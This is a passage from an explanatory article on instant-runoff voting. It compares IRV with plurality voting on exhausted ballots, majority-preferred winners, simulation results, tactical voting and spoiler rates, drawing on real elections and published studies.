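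Defenders of IRV reply that exhausted ballots are not unusual. FairVote's *What if Voters Don't Rank all the Candidates?* compares them to votes for minor candidates in a plurality election, or to the drop in turnout before a separate runoff. A federal appeals court reasoned similarly in *Dudum v. Arntz* (2011), holding that officials do count exhausted ballots, but for losing candidates. FairVote's *Promoting majority rule* adds that plurality voting wastes far more votes. In Maine's primary for governor, Janet Mills led the first round with 33 percent and won the final round 54 to 46. More than 80 percent of the votes that might have been wasted on other candidates counted in that final round.

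That argument supports preferring IRV to plurality voting, but it doesn't defend the majority claim well. As Burnett and Kogan point out, anyone who makes it concedes that an IRV winner may have only a plurality of all votes. They also object to the comparison with plurality voting, since most American local elections use a two-round runoff. But runoffs lose voters too, and Burnett and Kogan acknowledge that turnout used to fall sharply in San Francisco's runoffs.

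Graham-Squire and McCune offer a better defence, which is that sometimes no majority exists. Suppose 40 voters care only about A, 35 only about B and 25 only about C. A beats B by 40 to 35 and C by 40 to 25, but no counting rule could give any candidate the support of more than half the voters.

It is unclear how many exhausted ballots come from this kind of indifference. Burnett and Kogan think indifference is an unlikely explanation in the four elections they studied, because the finalists had starkly different politics. They suspect that many voters knew too little to rank more candidates. Whatever the reason, a counting rule cannot recover a preference that a voter never recorded. But the defence is much weaker for the 57 elections in which a rank limit also played a part, because some of those voters may have preferred one finalist but had no room to express it.

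### Short ballots can change who is majority-preferred

Leaving candidates unranked affects Condorcet's benchmark as well as the winner's share. If 25 of R's 34 supporters in the earlier 100-voter election ranked only R, they would still prefer C to L, but their ballots would no longer show it.

| Comparison | With full rankings | With 25 short ballots |
|---|---|---|
| C against L | 62 to 38 | 37 to 38 |
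| C against R | 66 to 34 | 66 to 34 |
| L against R | 54 to 46 | 54 to 46 |

L now beats C by one vote and becomes the majority-preferred candidate. Every round of the IRV count is the same as before, with officials eliminating C first and L then beating R. A Condorcet failure has become an apparent success because 25 voters ranked only their first choice. Some recorded successes in real elections could be of this kind, and some recorded failures might disappear if every voter had ranked all the candidates.

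The result depends on treating all unranked candidates as tied for last. Dickerson and colleagues prefer this reading because it uses exactly the information voters provided, and they note that election offices in effect do the same. At least three other readings are possible.

One approach is to treat an unranked candidate as not comparable with any other, including those the voter ranked. *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (2025) suggests that this may be appropriate in some circumstances, and some voting websites offer it. It makes sense when voters leave out options they have never heard of, but in a public election it can give absurd results. If 51 voters name only A and 49 rank B first and A second, B beats A by 49 to 0, because the 51 ballots count as expressing no preference between the two.

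A more cautious approach is to consider every full ranking that is consistent with the ballots. A *necessary winner* wins however the missing rankings are filled in, and a *possible winner* wins in at least one way of filling them in. *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners Given Partial Orders* (2014) is based on this distinction. In Alaska, Begich would beat Palin in every case, because his lead of 37,599 votes is larger than the 23,747 ballots that ranked neither of them. His lead over Peltola is less secure. She would have beaten him if about 70 percent of the 21,272 voters who ranked only Palin actually preferred Peltola to Begich.

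That is possible but very unlikely, since 90 percent of Palin's supporters who ranked a second choice picked Begich. A third approach uses such evidence to estimate the missing preferences. McCune and Wilson, for example, complete single-candidate ballots in proportion to the full rankings. If Alaska's short ballots are divided in the same proportions as other ballots with the same first preference, Begich would beat Peltola by about 107,100 votes to 81,500, with 57 percent of all ballots, and Peltola would beat Palin with 50.6 percent. Both winners would have absolute majorities, and Begich would still be the majority-preferred candidate whom IRV failed to elect.

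*Simpler Than You Think* (2026) applied several estimates of this kind to 110 recent elections in New York, Alaska and Portland, Oregon, and found three in which completing the exhausted ballots would probably have changed the winner. The largest was New York's 2021 Democratic primary for mayor, in which Eric Adams beat Kathryn Garcia by 404,513 to 397,316. Another 140,202 ballots ranked neither candidate, so Adams had 42.9 percent of all ballots.

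In models that ignored the first preferences on those exhausted ballots, Garcia had almost no chance of overtaking Adams. When the researchers matched each exhausted ballot with full rankings that had the same first preference, she won with high probability. In that case she would have beaten Adams head-to-head, so he would not have been the majority-preferred candidate. Enough voters had left some of their five places empty to produce this result, so New York's limit of five rankings was not responsible.

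## What do models of voters predict, and why do they disagree with the record?

In models of voters, as in real ballots, IRV elects the majority-preferred candidate more often than plurality voting does, but both rules fail far more often in the models. IRV missed that candidate in two of the 538 American elections that Todd and Volić analysed, whereas in simulations it usually misses 3 to 40 percent of the time. Much of the difference arises because the models draw candidates at random, which produces close three-way races far more often than real elections do.

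### Voters with random preferences

The simplest models generate voters' rankings at random, with no political assumptions. Three candidates can be ranked in six ways, and under *impartial culture* each voter independently picks one of the six with equal probability. Under *impartial anonymous culture*, every way of dividing the voters among the six rankings is equally likely, so a given division in which one ranking has half of the votes is just as likely as one that splits them almost evenly.

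Both models' predictions can be calculated exactly for very large electorates. McCune and Wilson refer readers to a 2017 book by the voting theorists William Gehrlein and Dominique Lepelley for such calculations.

Impartial anonymous culture represents each electorate as a point whose six coordinates are the shares of voters with each of the six possible rankings. All points are equally likely, so the probability of an outcome is the fraction of the space's volume in which it occurs. A given candidate, M, beats both rivals head-to-head in 5/16 of the space. IRV fails to elect such an M only when M also has the fewest first preferences, and both conditions hold in 17/1728 of the space. Dividing the second fraction by the first gives IRV a failure rate of 17/540, or 3.1 percent. The same method gives plurality voting a failure rate of 16/135, or 11.9 percent.

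Impartial culture needs a different calculation, because in a large electorate every ranking gets almost exactly a sixth of the votes and only small random deviations decide the result. Plurality voting does much worse here, while IRV does about as well as before:

| Three candidates, very large electorate | Impartial culture | Impartial anonymous culture |
|---|---|---|
| Elections with a majority-preferred candidate | 91.2% | 93.8% |
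| Plurality voting elects that candidate | 75.7% | 88.1% |
| IRV elects that candidate | 96.3% | 96.9% |

Both rules elect the majority-preferred candidate less often when a fourth candidate is added. Accurate Democracy, a voting-reform site, reproduces simulations that the political scientists John Chamberlin and Michael Cohen published in 1978. With four candidates and 1,000 voters under impartial culture, plurality voting elected the majority-preferred candidate 69 percent of the time and IRV 92 percent.

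These figures are not forecasts, because real elections are almost never as close as those the impartial-culture model produces. With a million voters, each of three candidates in the model typically gets within about 500 votes of a third of the total. McCune and Wilson describe the model as a "worst-case" environment in which odd results are relatively likely.

Impartial anonymous culture predicts a higher IRV failure rate than real elections show, even though it closely matches how often a candidate wins a majority of first preferences. That happens in 56 percent of the model's elections and 54 percent of those in Fox and Bruyns's American collection. Among the model's remaining elections with a majority-preferred candidate, IRV fails to elect that candidate 7.9 percent of the time and plurality voting fails 29.6 percent of the time. In Graham-Squire and McCune's comparable sample of real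 elections, IRV failed 1.1 percent of the time.

### Voters on a line, candidates at random

In spatial models, voters and candidates have positions on one or more issues, and each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. Samuel Merrill's 1984 comparison of voting rules was an early benchmark. Accurate Democracy's *Different uses for voting* credits him with coining the term "Condorcet efficiency".

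Chamberlin and Cohen had already tried such a model in 1978, with four candidates, four issues and 1,000 voters. They varied how widely the candidates were dispersed:

| Dispersion of candidates | Plurality voting | IRV | Coombs rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 27% | 32% | 81% |
| Medium | 33% | 60% | 99% |
| High | 70% | 84% | 99% |

IRV's efficiency falls from 92 percent under impartial culture to 32 percent when the candidates bunch together, as one would expect from the centre squeeze. The Coombs rule, which eliminates the candidate with the most last-place rankings, does far better on the same preferences.

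The results are sensitive to seemingly minor details, such as the number of voters. At low dispersion, IRV's efficiency was 32 percent with 1,000 voters but 72 percent with 21. This is probably because a group of 21 is often lopsided by chance, so its majority-preferred candidate is less often surrounded by rivals.

In one spatial model that can be solved exactly, voters are spread evenly along a line and three candidates are drawn from them at random. The majority-preferred candidate is the one nearest the median voter. In half of the draws, this is one of the two outer candidates, who has a majority of first preferences and wins under both rules. In the other half, it is the middle candidate, who ranks first in first preferences in 4/36 of all draws, second in 7/36 and third in 7/36. Plurality voting elects the middle candidate only from first place, while IRV does so from first or second.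 Plurality voting therefore elects the majority-preferred candidate in 61 percent of all draws and IRV in 81 percent.

IRV fails to elect the majority-preferred candidate in almost a fifth of these elections, even though the electorate has no opposing camps and every voter ranks all three candidates.

IRV elects extreme candidates less often than plurality voting does. Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg proved that when voters are spread evenly along the line, IRV elects someone from the middle two-thirds whenever any candidate stands there. Three randomly placed candidates all fall outside that zone once in 27 draws, so IRV elects someone from the outer sixths 3.7 percent of the time. Plurality voting has no such guarantee and does so 11.3 percent of the time.

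The theorem limits how far the winner can be from the centre, but it doesn't determine how often the winner is majority-preferred. IRV can fail to elect the majority-preferred candidate in a fifth of elections and still rarely elect an extreme one.

### What does polarisation do?

*Ranked Choice Voting and Political Polarization* (Atkinson and Ganz, 2023) isolates the effect of polarisation by fixing one candidate, M, at the median voter's position. It draws one rival at random from the voters on the left and one from those on the right. M is always majority-preferred, so M wins if it survives the first round.

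Polarisation affects M's chances in two opposite ways. Voters who move away from the centre are more likely to rank a rival first, which hurts M. But the rivals come from the same electorate, so they move outward too, and a more distant rival leaves more voters closer to M. Which effect is stronger depends on who moves.

Suppose the line runs from −1 to 1. The boundary between M's supporters and a rival's is halfway between the two candidates, so it is never further out than ½. Voters beyond ½ on either side always rank a rival first, and M can compete only for the rest. Atkinson and Ganz start with voters spread evenly and consider two ways of making them more extreme. Applied to both sides of the line, these changes have very different effects on M's chances:

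| Electorate | M wins under plurality voting | M wins under IRV |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Half of those between ½ and ¾ move beyond ¾ | 21.4% | 42.7% |
| Half of those between 0 and ½ move beyond ½ | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, people who would never have voted for M become more extreme. M loses no supporters, the rivals move outward, and M wins more often. In the third row, voters leave the centre. Even with both rivals at the ends of the line, M gets only 25 percent of first preferences and each rival gets 37.5 percent.

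Atkinson and Ganz think that American politics is moving toward the case in the third row. They cite a Pew survey that found 64 percent of Republicans to the right of the median Democrat in 1994 and 95 percent in 2017. But that figure would also rise if conservatives moved to the Republican Party and liberals to the Democratic Party without anyone's opinions changing. Their other source, which estimates individual voters' positions and finds two distinct peaks, is stronger evidence of an empty centre.

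### The simulation of every state

The most disputed simulation applies this reasoning to the whole country. Atkinson, Foley and Ganz (2024), in *Beyond the Spoiler Effect*, used survey responses from more than 50,000 Americans to predict what IRV would do in each state. They drew on the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey of political attitudes. McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, describe the method:

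1. Divide a line from −0.5 to 0.5 into five equal segments. Strong Democrats go in the leftmost, other Democrats and those leaning Democratic in the next, people who lean to neither party in the middle, and Republicans likewise on the right.
2. Place 100,000 voters on the line in the proportions found in the state's survey.
3. Pick four of those voters at random to be the candidates, the number that Alaska's system allows.
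4. Have every voter rank all four from nearest to farthest, then find the IRV winner and the majority-preferred candidate.
5. Repeat many times. McCune and colleagues give the number as 100,000 elections per state, while Foley's summary of an earlier draft on Election Law Blog gives 250,000.

In every state, the IRV winner tended to be further from the median voter than the majority-preferred candidate was. The gap was much larger in states such as Arizona, where voters cluster at both ends of the political spectrum.

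Hill (2025), in *Shaky political "science" misses mark on ranked choice voting*, quotes the study as finding that IRV "selects the Condorcet winner in only 60% of elections". This is plausible for the model, because IRV fails to elect the Condorcet winner 19 percent of the time with three random candidates and evenly spread voters, and this simulation has a fourth candidate and, in most states, fewer voters near the centre.

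Hill, who supports IRV, thinks the figure proves that the model does not reflect reality, because IRV has elected the majority-preferred candidate in about 99 percent of real elections. He objects that the researchers made up votes and candidates when they could have used ballots from nearly a thousand real elections.

Hill is right about the record, and 60 percent would be a very bad forecast of how IRV performs in a typical American election. But the researchers asked what would happen if every state adopted IRV, and real ballots cannot show that, because most states have never used it and much of the American record comes from a few Democratic cities. Hill also says that the study found IRV increases polarisation. The study compared IRV with other ways of counting ranked ballots, so its main result gives no reason to prefer plurality voting.

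### What happens when voters rank fewer candidates?

McCune and colleagues rebuilt the simulation with voters who behave less perfectly. They also switched to a survey question that asks people to place themselves on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative, because somebody far to the left of the Democrats may not call themselves a strong Democrat, and a libertarian may lean to neither party without being a centrist.

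Voters fell into three clusters based on their answers: liberal, middle of the road and conservative. To test a more polarised electorate, the researchers made a second version that moved many of the middle group to one side or the other according to their party. They simulated 100,000 elections for each combination of state, electorate and number of candidates (three or four), under six sets of assumptions.

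The first set repeats the ideal conditions of the earlier study. Three others change one thing each:

- Voters rank only candidates close to them. The researchers chose the cutoff so that about a third of ballots name a single candidate, as in real American elections.
- Voters stay home unless some candidate is very close, which in three-candidate elections produces turnout of roughly 60 to 70 percent.
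- Voters misjudge each candidate's position by up to 0.14 in either direction, which changes more than half of the ballots in four-candidate elections.

A fifth set shortens ballots at random, and the last combines the three changes in the list. For each rule, the researchers measured the winner's average distance from the median voter. Their *Condorcet method* is a rule that elects whichever candidate is majority-preferred on the ballots cast. These are the averages across all states with four candidates and the more polarised electorate:

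| Voters' behaviour | Condorcet method | IRV | Plurality voting | IRV's extra distance over Condorcet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.101 | 0.142 | 0.197 | 40.6% |
| Rank only nearby candidates | 0.144 | 0.148 | 0.197 | 2.8% |
| Shorten ballots at random | 0.129 | 0.152 | 0.197 | 17.8% |
| Stay home if nobody is close | 0.140 | 0.182 | 0.203 | 30.0% |
| Misjudge positions | 0.101 | 0.141 | 0.212 | 39.6% |
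| Nearby only, stay home and misjudge | 0.173 | 0.183 | 0.203 | 5.8% |

Short ballots account for most of the change. When voters rank only nearby candidates, IRV's extra distance falls from 40.6 percent to 2.8 percent. Voters' misjudgments of the candidates make almost no difference, even though they alter many ballots. In the version with three clusters of voters, the extra distance starts lower, at about 30 percent with four candidates, and falls to about 8 percent under the combined assumptions.

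The gap between IRV and the Condorcet method closes because the Condorcet method's winners move away from the median voter, from an average distance of 0.101 to 0.144. IRV's winners also move slightly farther away, from 0.142 to 0.148.

For example, suppose candidates L, M and R are at −0.3, 0 and 0.35, with 42 voters at −0.4, 18 at 0 and 40 at 0.4. If every voter ranks all three, M beats L head to head by 58 to 42 and R by 60 to 40. But IRV eliminates M, who has only 18 first preferences, and elects L.

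Now suppose voters rank only candidates within 0.37 of themselves, the cutoff that McCune and colleagues use for three candidates. Voters at either end no longer rank M, who is 0.4 away, so M loses to L by 42 votes to 18 and to R by 40 to 18. L becomes the majority-preferred candidate on the ballots, and IRV still elects L. The failure therefore no longer appears in the ballots, as happened when 25 voters shortened theirs in the 100-voter election.

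Whether this resembles real elections depends a good deal on whether short ballots come mainly from voters far from the other candidates. Shortening ballots at random produces a similar number of single-candidate ballots but leaves a gap of 17.8 percent. McCune and colleagues know of no thorough study of why voters stop ranking. They also concede that their distance cutoff can give odd results, since a voter on the far left might well rank a moderate conservative in order to put a more extreme one last.

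The Alaska ballots don't settle why the models disagree with the record. Begich was majority-preferred even though about 36 percent of Palin's supporters ranked only her. But instant-runoff voting's failure to elect him was visible only because enough partisans ranked him, the middle candidate.

In four-candidate elections in Michigan, using the three-cluster electorate and the combined assumptions, IRV and the Condorcet method chose different winners about 35 percent of the time, even though their winners were, on average, similarly far from the median voter. IRV elected more candidates who were somewhat liberal or middle of the road, and the Condorcet method elected more who were somewhat conservative. The study therefore weakens the claim that IRV elects more extreme candidates than a Condorcet method would, but it does not show that IRV usually elects the majority-preferred candidate.

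Plurality winners were, on average, the farthest from the median voter in every row of the table, but IRV's advantage over plurality voting also shrank, from 0.055 under ideal conditions to 0.020 under the combined assumptions. If the simulation is evidence that a Condorcet method would improve little on IRV, it is also evidence that IRV improves on plurality voting by less than it would under ideal conditions.

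Short ballots don't close the gap in every model. *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules* describes more than half a million simulated Senate elections based on another survey, the American National Election Studies. The simulations varied polarisation, party loyalty, the number of candidates and how many of them voters ranked. Rules that meet the Condorcet criterion consistently outperformed those that do not, including plurality voting and IRV, which scored lower on every measure.

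### Does either rule elect the least popular candidate?

When a voting rule fails to elect the majority-preferred candidate, the winner may still be widely acceptable or may be the worst in the field. By one common definition, the worst candidate is the Condorcet loser, who would lose to every other candidate head-to-head. IRV never elects the Condorcet loser, but in three-candidate elections that have one, plurality voting does so 3.7 percent of the time under impartial culture and 3.0 percent under impartial anonymous culture.

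The first figure equals IRV's rate of missing the majority-preferred candidate under impartial culture because that model is symmetric. Each ranking is as likely to be slightly more common than expected as slightly less common. Reversing all these deviations turns a majority-preferred candidate with the fewest first preferences into a Condorcet loser with the most, so the two outcomes are equally likely.

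McCune and Wilson tested IRV against other definitions of the weakest of three candidates. One is the candidate with the lowest Borda score, which awards points for each place on the ballot. Another is the candidate with the most last places. A third, available only in spatial models, is the candidate with the greatest total distance from the voters. They ran 100,000 elections for each spatial model and also examined real ballots, filling in missing rankings in proportion to the complete ones. The table shows how often IRV elected the weakest candidate by each definition:

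| Elections | Lowest Borda score | Most last places | Greatest total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | 2.8% | 7.2% | n/a |
| Impartial anonymous culture | 1.8% | 6.4% | n/a |
| One issue, voters clustered in the centre | 1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |
| One issue, two equal camps | 8.9% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Two issues, two equal camps on each | 12.1% | 8.5% | 2.7% |
| 401 American elections | 0.2% | 2.7% | n/a |
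| 325 Australian elections | 0.3% | 5.8% | n/a |

The zeros follow from a short proof. When voters rank three candidates by distance on a single line, nobody ranks the middle one last. The other two split all the last-place rankings, so whichever has more of them is the last choice of a majority. That candidate would lose to either rival head-to-head and so cannot win IRV's final round.

Polarisation makes weak winners more likely by most of these measures, and in the spatial models weak candidates usually win after a centre squeeze. When the electorate has two equal camps, short ballots raise the risk of a weak winner by one measure and lower it by another. If there are two camps on each of two issues and a random 35 percent of voters rank only one candidate, IRV elects the candidate with the greatest total distance from voters 21.2 percent of the time, up from 2.7 percent. It elects the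 candidate with the lowest Borda score less than half a percent of the time, down from 12.1 percent.

Plurality voting is much more likely than IRV to elect the candidate with the greatest total distance from voters. On Borda scores, however, plurality voting compares well with IRV in very polarised electorates. Typically, two candidates split one camp's first-place votes and the third gets all of the other camp's. The third candidate wins under plurality voting and has enough first-place votes to avoid the lowest Borda score.

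In 19 of 325 Australian elections, IRV elected the candidate whom the most voters ranked last. This would be impossible if every voter ranked the candidates by distance on a single line. Some of the 19 cases may come from the filled-in rankings, but a single line is still too simple a model of those voters.

### Why do the models predict so many more failures?

The law professor Nicholas Stephanopoulos reviewed American research and analysed almost 200 foreign IRV elections. According to the study's abstract on Election Law Blog, he concluded that IRV almost always elects the majority-preferred candidate in actual rather than simulated elections. In a single project, the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy similarly found that Condorcet methods looked slightly better than IRV in millions of simulated elections but almost always agreed with it in real ones.

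The even line with three random candidates helps to explain the difference, because it leaves out polarisation and short ballots. IRV fails in two steps. The majority-preferred candidate must first have less than a third of the vote when three candidates remain, and must then finish last. The next table compares the model with Graham-Squire and McCune's American elections, leaving out majority winners in both:

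| | Random candidates on an even line | American elections |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-preferred candidate has less than a third | 55.6% | At least 3.9% |
| IRV misses that candidate when this happens | 70% | At most 28.6% |
| Overall IRV failure rate | 38.9% | 1.1% |

The American percentages in the first two rows are rough because they rest on only seven elections. Even so, most of the difference seems to come from the first step. The majority-preferred candidate is in danger in more than half of these elections under the model, but only occasionally in the record.

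When a model picks candidates at random from the electorate, every candidate is a serious contender, because each wins all the voters who are closer to them than to any rival. Real candidates also differ in fame, experience and money, and many attract few votes whatever their position. McCune and colleagues did not simulate five or more candidates because they know of no single-winner IRV election with that many viable ones. A race with two strong candidates and three weak ones usually becomes a two-person contest, which the majority-preferred candidate wins.

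So the 60 percent and the 99 percent in Hill's complaint could both be right. If one race in 36 had several strong, well-spaced contenders, and IRV missed the majority-preferred candidate in 40 percent of those races and in no others, its overall failure rate would be 1.1 percent.

Polarisation probably widens the difference further. The state simulations include electorates with large camps on both sides and few people between them, while most of the American ballots come from cities where one party dominates. If closely divided states adopted IRV and strong candidates ran on the left, in the centre and on the right, the failure rate could rise well above 1 percent. The models give good reason to expect an increase, but their estimates of its size depend heavily on assumptions. *Disagreement of Counting Methods in Simulated Ranked Preference Elections* (Calia and Sivek, 2023) compared six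 counting methods under several models of voters and found a range of probabilities that the choice of method would decide the winner.

Voters in most models also rank more of the candidates than real voters do. Some of the difference between 60 and 99 percent may therefore come from real failures that go undetected because voters leave candidates unranked, although nobody knows how many there are.

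## Does the comparison hold when voters and candidates adapt to the rule?

The American figures for plurality voting come from counting the first choices on ranked ballots as plurality votes. *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections* (Calia, Conigliari and colleagues, 2023) uses the same method but warns that some voters might have picked someone else if they had only one choice. Under plurality voting, voters often abandon a favourite who has no chance of winning, and parties hold primaries to avoid splitting their vote. Both can make plurality voting perform better or worse than the ranked ballots suggest. IRV also gives some voters a reason to vote tactically, though less often.

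### How would the same people vote with only one choice?

Supporters of a weak candidate have a reason to switch to a front-runner. Volić and colleagues suggest that some people who preferred Jill Stein, the Green candidate for president in 2024, might have voted for Kamala Harris instead.

Voters who switch from their first choice can elect the majority-preferred candidate. In the earlier election, A won with 40 votes to B's 35 and C's 25. All 25 of C's supporters prefer B to A, and B needs only six of them to switch to win by 41 to 40. A primary would also elect B if B and C belonged to one party and only their 60 supporters voted in it. B would beat C by 35 to 25 in the primary and then A by 60 to 40 in the general election.

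In the 100-voter election, the majority-preferred candidate, C, still loses when voters and candidates adapt in the same ways. C has the fewest first preferences, so C's 28 supporters seem to be wasting their votes. If they all switch to whichever of L and R they prefer, L wins by 54 to 46 and C gets no votes, although 62 voters prefer C to L. A joint primary for C and R doesn't help C either, because R wins it by 34 to 28 and then loses to L.

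The IRV count also ends 54 to 46. If all the supporters of the third-placed candidate in a three-candidate race switch to the front-runner they prefer, their votes move just as IRV would transfer them, so plurality voting elects the IRV winner. Treating first ranks as plurality votes therefore probably overstates how often plurality voting would miss a majority-preferred candidate who is running second, because some of the third candidate's supporters would have switched.

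How much they overstate it depends on which candidates voters think can win. If 11 of R's supporters in the 100-voter election decided that C had a better chance than R of beating L and voted for C, C would win the plurality count by 39 to 38. But a poll of first preferences would show C in last place, so R's supporters would have no reason to think C had the better chance.

Primaries are meant to prevent vote splitting, but it can also happen within them. Volić and colleagues say that Marco Rubio, Ted Cruz and John Kasich split the anti-Trump vote in the 2016 Republican primaries. The plurality ballots can't show whether any of the three would have beaten Donald Trump head-to-head.

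### Is it safe to rank sincerely under IRV?

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies that with three or more candidates, any democratic voting rule sometimes rewards an insincere ballot. Dellis and Kröger (2024) point out in *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting?* that this conflicts with FairVote's promise that IRV "frees voters from worrying about how others will vote".

According to FairVote's *Comparing single-winner voting methods*, IRV is immune to *burying* (ranking a strong rival insincerely low) and *bullet voting* (ranking only one candidate for tactical reasons). Neither tactic can help a voter's favourite, because an IRV count ignores a ballot's lower rankings until the favourite is eliminated.

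Voters can still benefit from compromising under instant-runoff voting. Graham-Squire and McCune found that in seven of their 182 elections (3.8 percent), some voters could have elected someone they preferred to the winner by ranking that candidate first. Their ballot table for San Francisco's 2020 District 7 election implies an eighth case, which would raise the rate to 4.4 percent.

By Condorcet's standard, compromising could have improved the result in two of the eight elections, Burlington in 2009 and Alaska in August 2022, by electing the majority-preferred candidate who lost under IRV. The 2021 Minneapolis election had no majority-preferred candidate because the majority preferences formed a cycle. In the other five, IRV elected the majority-preferred candidate, so successful compromising would have put someone else in office.

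Plurality voting is open to the same tactic far more often. Voters who prefer a losing candidate to the winner can elect that candidate whenever they outnumber the voters who ranked the winner first, even if the winner is majority-preferred. In the 2021 Queens primary, for example, Richards was majority-preferred and led Crowley by 192 votes. Under plurality voting, 193 of the more than 10,000 Van Bramer supporters who preferred Crowley to Richards could have elected her by switching, if nobody else had switched. Under IRV, switching would have gained them nothing, because the count transferred their ballots to her anyway.

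### Pierce County and San Francisco: tactics with narrow limits

In Pierce County's 2008 race for county executive, 27,661 voters ranked Bunney first, Goings second and McCarthy, the eventual winner, last. By putting Goings first, some of them could have got their second choice instead of their third. The table shows what happens if nobody does this, if 15,000 do, and if all of them do:

| | Nobody | 15,000 voters | All 27,661 |
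|---|---|---|---|
| Bunney | 118,690 | 103,690 | 91,029 |
| McCarthy | 92,208 | 92,208 | 92,208 |
| Goings | 77,427 | 92,427 | 105,088 |
| First out | Goings | McCarthy | Bunney |
| Final round | McCarthy 136,346, Bunney 132,292 | Goings 151,929, Bunney 116,020 | McCarthy 119,583, Goings 105,088 |

The tactic works only if McCarthy finishes last, because she would beat Goings in a final round. Goings therefore needs enough extra votes to pass McCarthy, but Bunney has to keep enough to stay ahead of her. Graham-Squire and McCune calculate that between 14,792 and 26,481 tactical votes would have elected Goings. (The lower limit in their ballot table is 14,782.) With more than 26,482, officials would eliminate Bunney, and McCarthy would beat Goings.

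Bunney lost the final round by only 4,054 votes, and his supporters would have had to foresee that loss. They would also have had to estimate both gaps and limit how many people took part. If they had succeeded, they would have replaced the majority-preferred candidate with one who lost to her by more than 14,000 votes.

San Francisco's election was open to a second tactic, *push-over* voting, in which voters help a weak candidate into the final round because their favourite can beat that candidate there. Melgar won, and 3,316 voters had ranked Engardio first and Nguyen second. Suppose some of them swap the two. On Graham-Squire and McCune's figures, the result depends on how many do it:

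| Voters who swap | Winner |
|---|---|
| 0 to 796 | Melgar |
| 798 to 802 | Engardio |
| 804 to 2,466 | Nguyen |
| 2,468 to 3,316 | Melgar |

The missing numbers produce ties. Engardio's supporters could have elected him this way only if between 798 and 802 of them had swapped. If a few more had swapped, the push-over candidate would have won.

### Do voters try these tactics?

Graham-Squire and McCune think that, of all these cases, only Alaska's August 2022 special election gave voters a realistic chance of seeing that they should compromise. Palin was well known and polarising, so her supporters could probably have guessed that she would lose to Peltola. About 2,600 of them who preferred Begich to Peltola could have elected him by ranking him first. Begich would still have won if more had done so, because he beat Peltola head-to-head.

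The same three candidates ran again in November, along with Chris Bye, who received less than 2 percent of the vote. Palin's supporters now had the August results to guide them, and Graham-Squire and McCune call those results poll data of the highest quality. Yet Palin again finished about 5,000 votes ahead of Begich. Peltola's support had grown, probably because turnout was higher, and she beat Palin by a wider margin than in August.

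Palin supporters who ranked Begich first as a compromise could not have elected him in November, because Peltola was by then the majority-preferred candidate. The rerun therefore shows only whether voters tried the tactic. Even that evidence is imperfect, because the two electorates were different and voters who switched in opposite directions could cancel out in the totals. Still, a large tactical shift from Palin to Begich should have narrowed the gap between them.

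McCune and Graham-Squire, writing for a general audience, suggest that Alaskans seem to have rejected the idea that IRV chose the wrong winner in August. The November result only weakly supports this, because a larger electorate could prefer Peltola to Begich even if the August voters had not changed their minds.

Dellis and Kröger tested tactical voting in a laboratory, where they could control voters' preferences and information. Participants had to pass a test on the rules before voting in elections with three or four candidates. They saw the ballots of computerised voters before casting their own, and the outcome determined how much money they earned. Each participant voted under both IRV and the Borda count, which also uses rankings. They faced each set of ballots twice in a row, so they had a chance to learn.

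Participants found the best tactical ballot less often under IRV than under Borda, and they didn't improve with experience. But few responded by voting sincerely. Many swapped their top two candidates, which Dellis and Kröger call *lifting*. Others copied the computerised voters. Participants would have earned more under IRV if they had submitted the ballots they used under Borda.

If real voters do the same, some recorded first preferences are not the voters' favourites. This could help a squeezed candidate. In the 100-voter election, C is the second choice of 72 voters, so C survives the first round if more than one in eleven voters of each kind swap their top two. But people in the experiment knew exactly how everyone else had voted and were paid according to the result. Real voters know much less and may have less reason to look for a tactic, so the experiment is a poor guide to how many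 would do the same.

### How often do the two rules have spoilers?

A spoiler, meaning any losing candidate whose removal would change the winner, need not be a minor one such as Ralph Nader, whom many people blame for Al Gore's defeat in 2000. Miller (2023), in *Ranked-choice voting and the spoiler effect*, worked out every possible case with three candidates. Let F, S and T be the candidates who come first, second and third in first preferences. Removing one of them leaves a head-to-head contest between the other two, so the head-to-head results determine who is a spoiler:

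| Head-to-head results | Plurality spoilers | IRV spoilers |
|---|---|---|
| F beats both | None | None |
| S beats both, F beats T | T | None |
| S beats both, T beats F | S and T | None |
| T beats both, F beats S | S | S |
| T beats both, S beats F | S and T | F |
| F beats S, S beats T, T beats F | S | S |
| F beats T, T beats S, S beats F | T | F |

Florida in 2000 fits the second row, with George W. Bush as F, Gore as S and Nader as T. IRV prevents this kind of spoiler because it eliminates T before the final round. Alaska's August election fits the fourth row, with Palin as S, and Burlington fits the fifth, with Wright as F.

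Every row with an IRV spoiler also has a plurality spoiler, and two rows have only plurality spoilers. So on the same three-candidate preferences, IRV cannot have more spoiled elections than plurality voting. Miller also shows that under both rules a spoiler exists exactly when the winner is not majority-preferred. With three candidates, the spoiler rate therefore equals the rate of Condorcet failures plus the rate of cycles, so a low spoiler rate is not separate evidence in IRV's favour.

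In the random models with three candidates, about 31 percent of plurality elections and 12 percent of IRV elections therefore have a spoiler under impartial culture. Under impartial anonymous culture, the figures are about 17 and 9 percent.

McCune and Wilson compared the two rules in simulations and on 170 American elections in a paper published in *Public Choice* in 2023. Miller reports that they found spoilers considerably less often under IRV. According to Graham-Squire and McCune, the 170 elections included two with an IRV spoiler. McCune and Wilson (2024), in *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections*, conclude that the earlier work largely supports IRV's reputation as nearly spoiler-proof when there is one seat to fill. Other collections give a similar rate, but English elections do not:

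| Elections | Plurality spoilers | IRV spoilers |
|---|---|---|
| McCune and Wilson, 170 American elections | n/a | 1.2% |
| Graham-Squire and McCune, 182 American elections | n/a | 1.6% |
| Calia and colleagues, 444 political and organisational elections | 6.5% | 1.1% |
| Miller, 2,642 English constituency elections | 11.3% | 4.6% |

Calia and colleagues counted 29 spoiler candidates under plurality voting and five under IRV. A single plurality election can have two spoilers, so the share of plurality elections that were spoiled may be lower than 6.5 percent.

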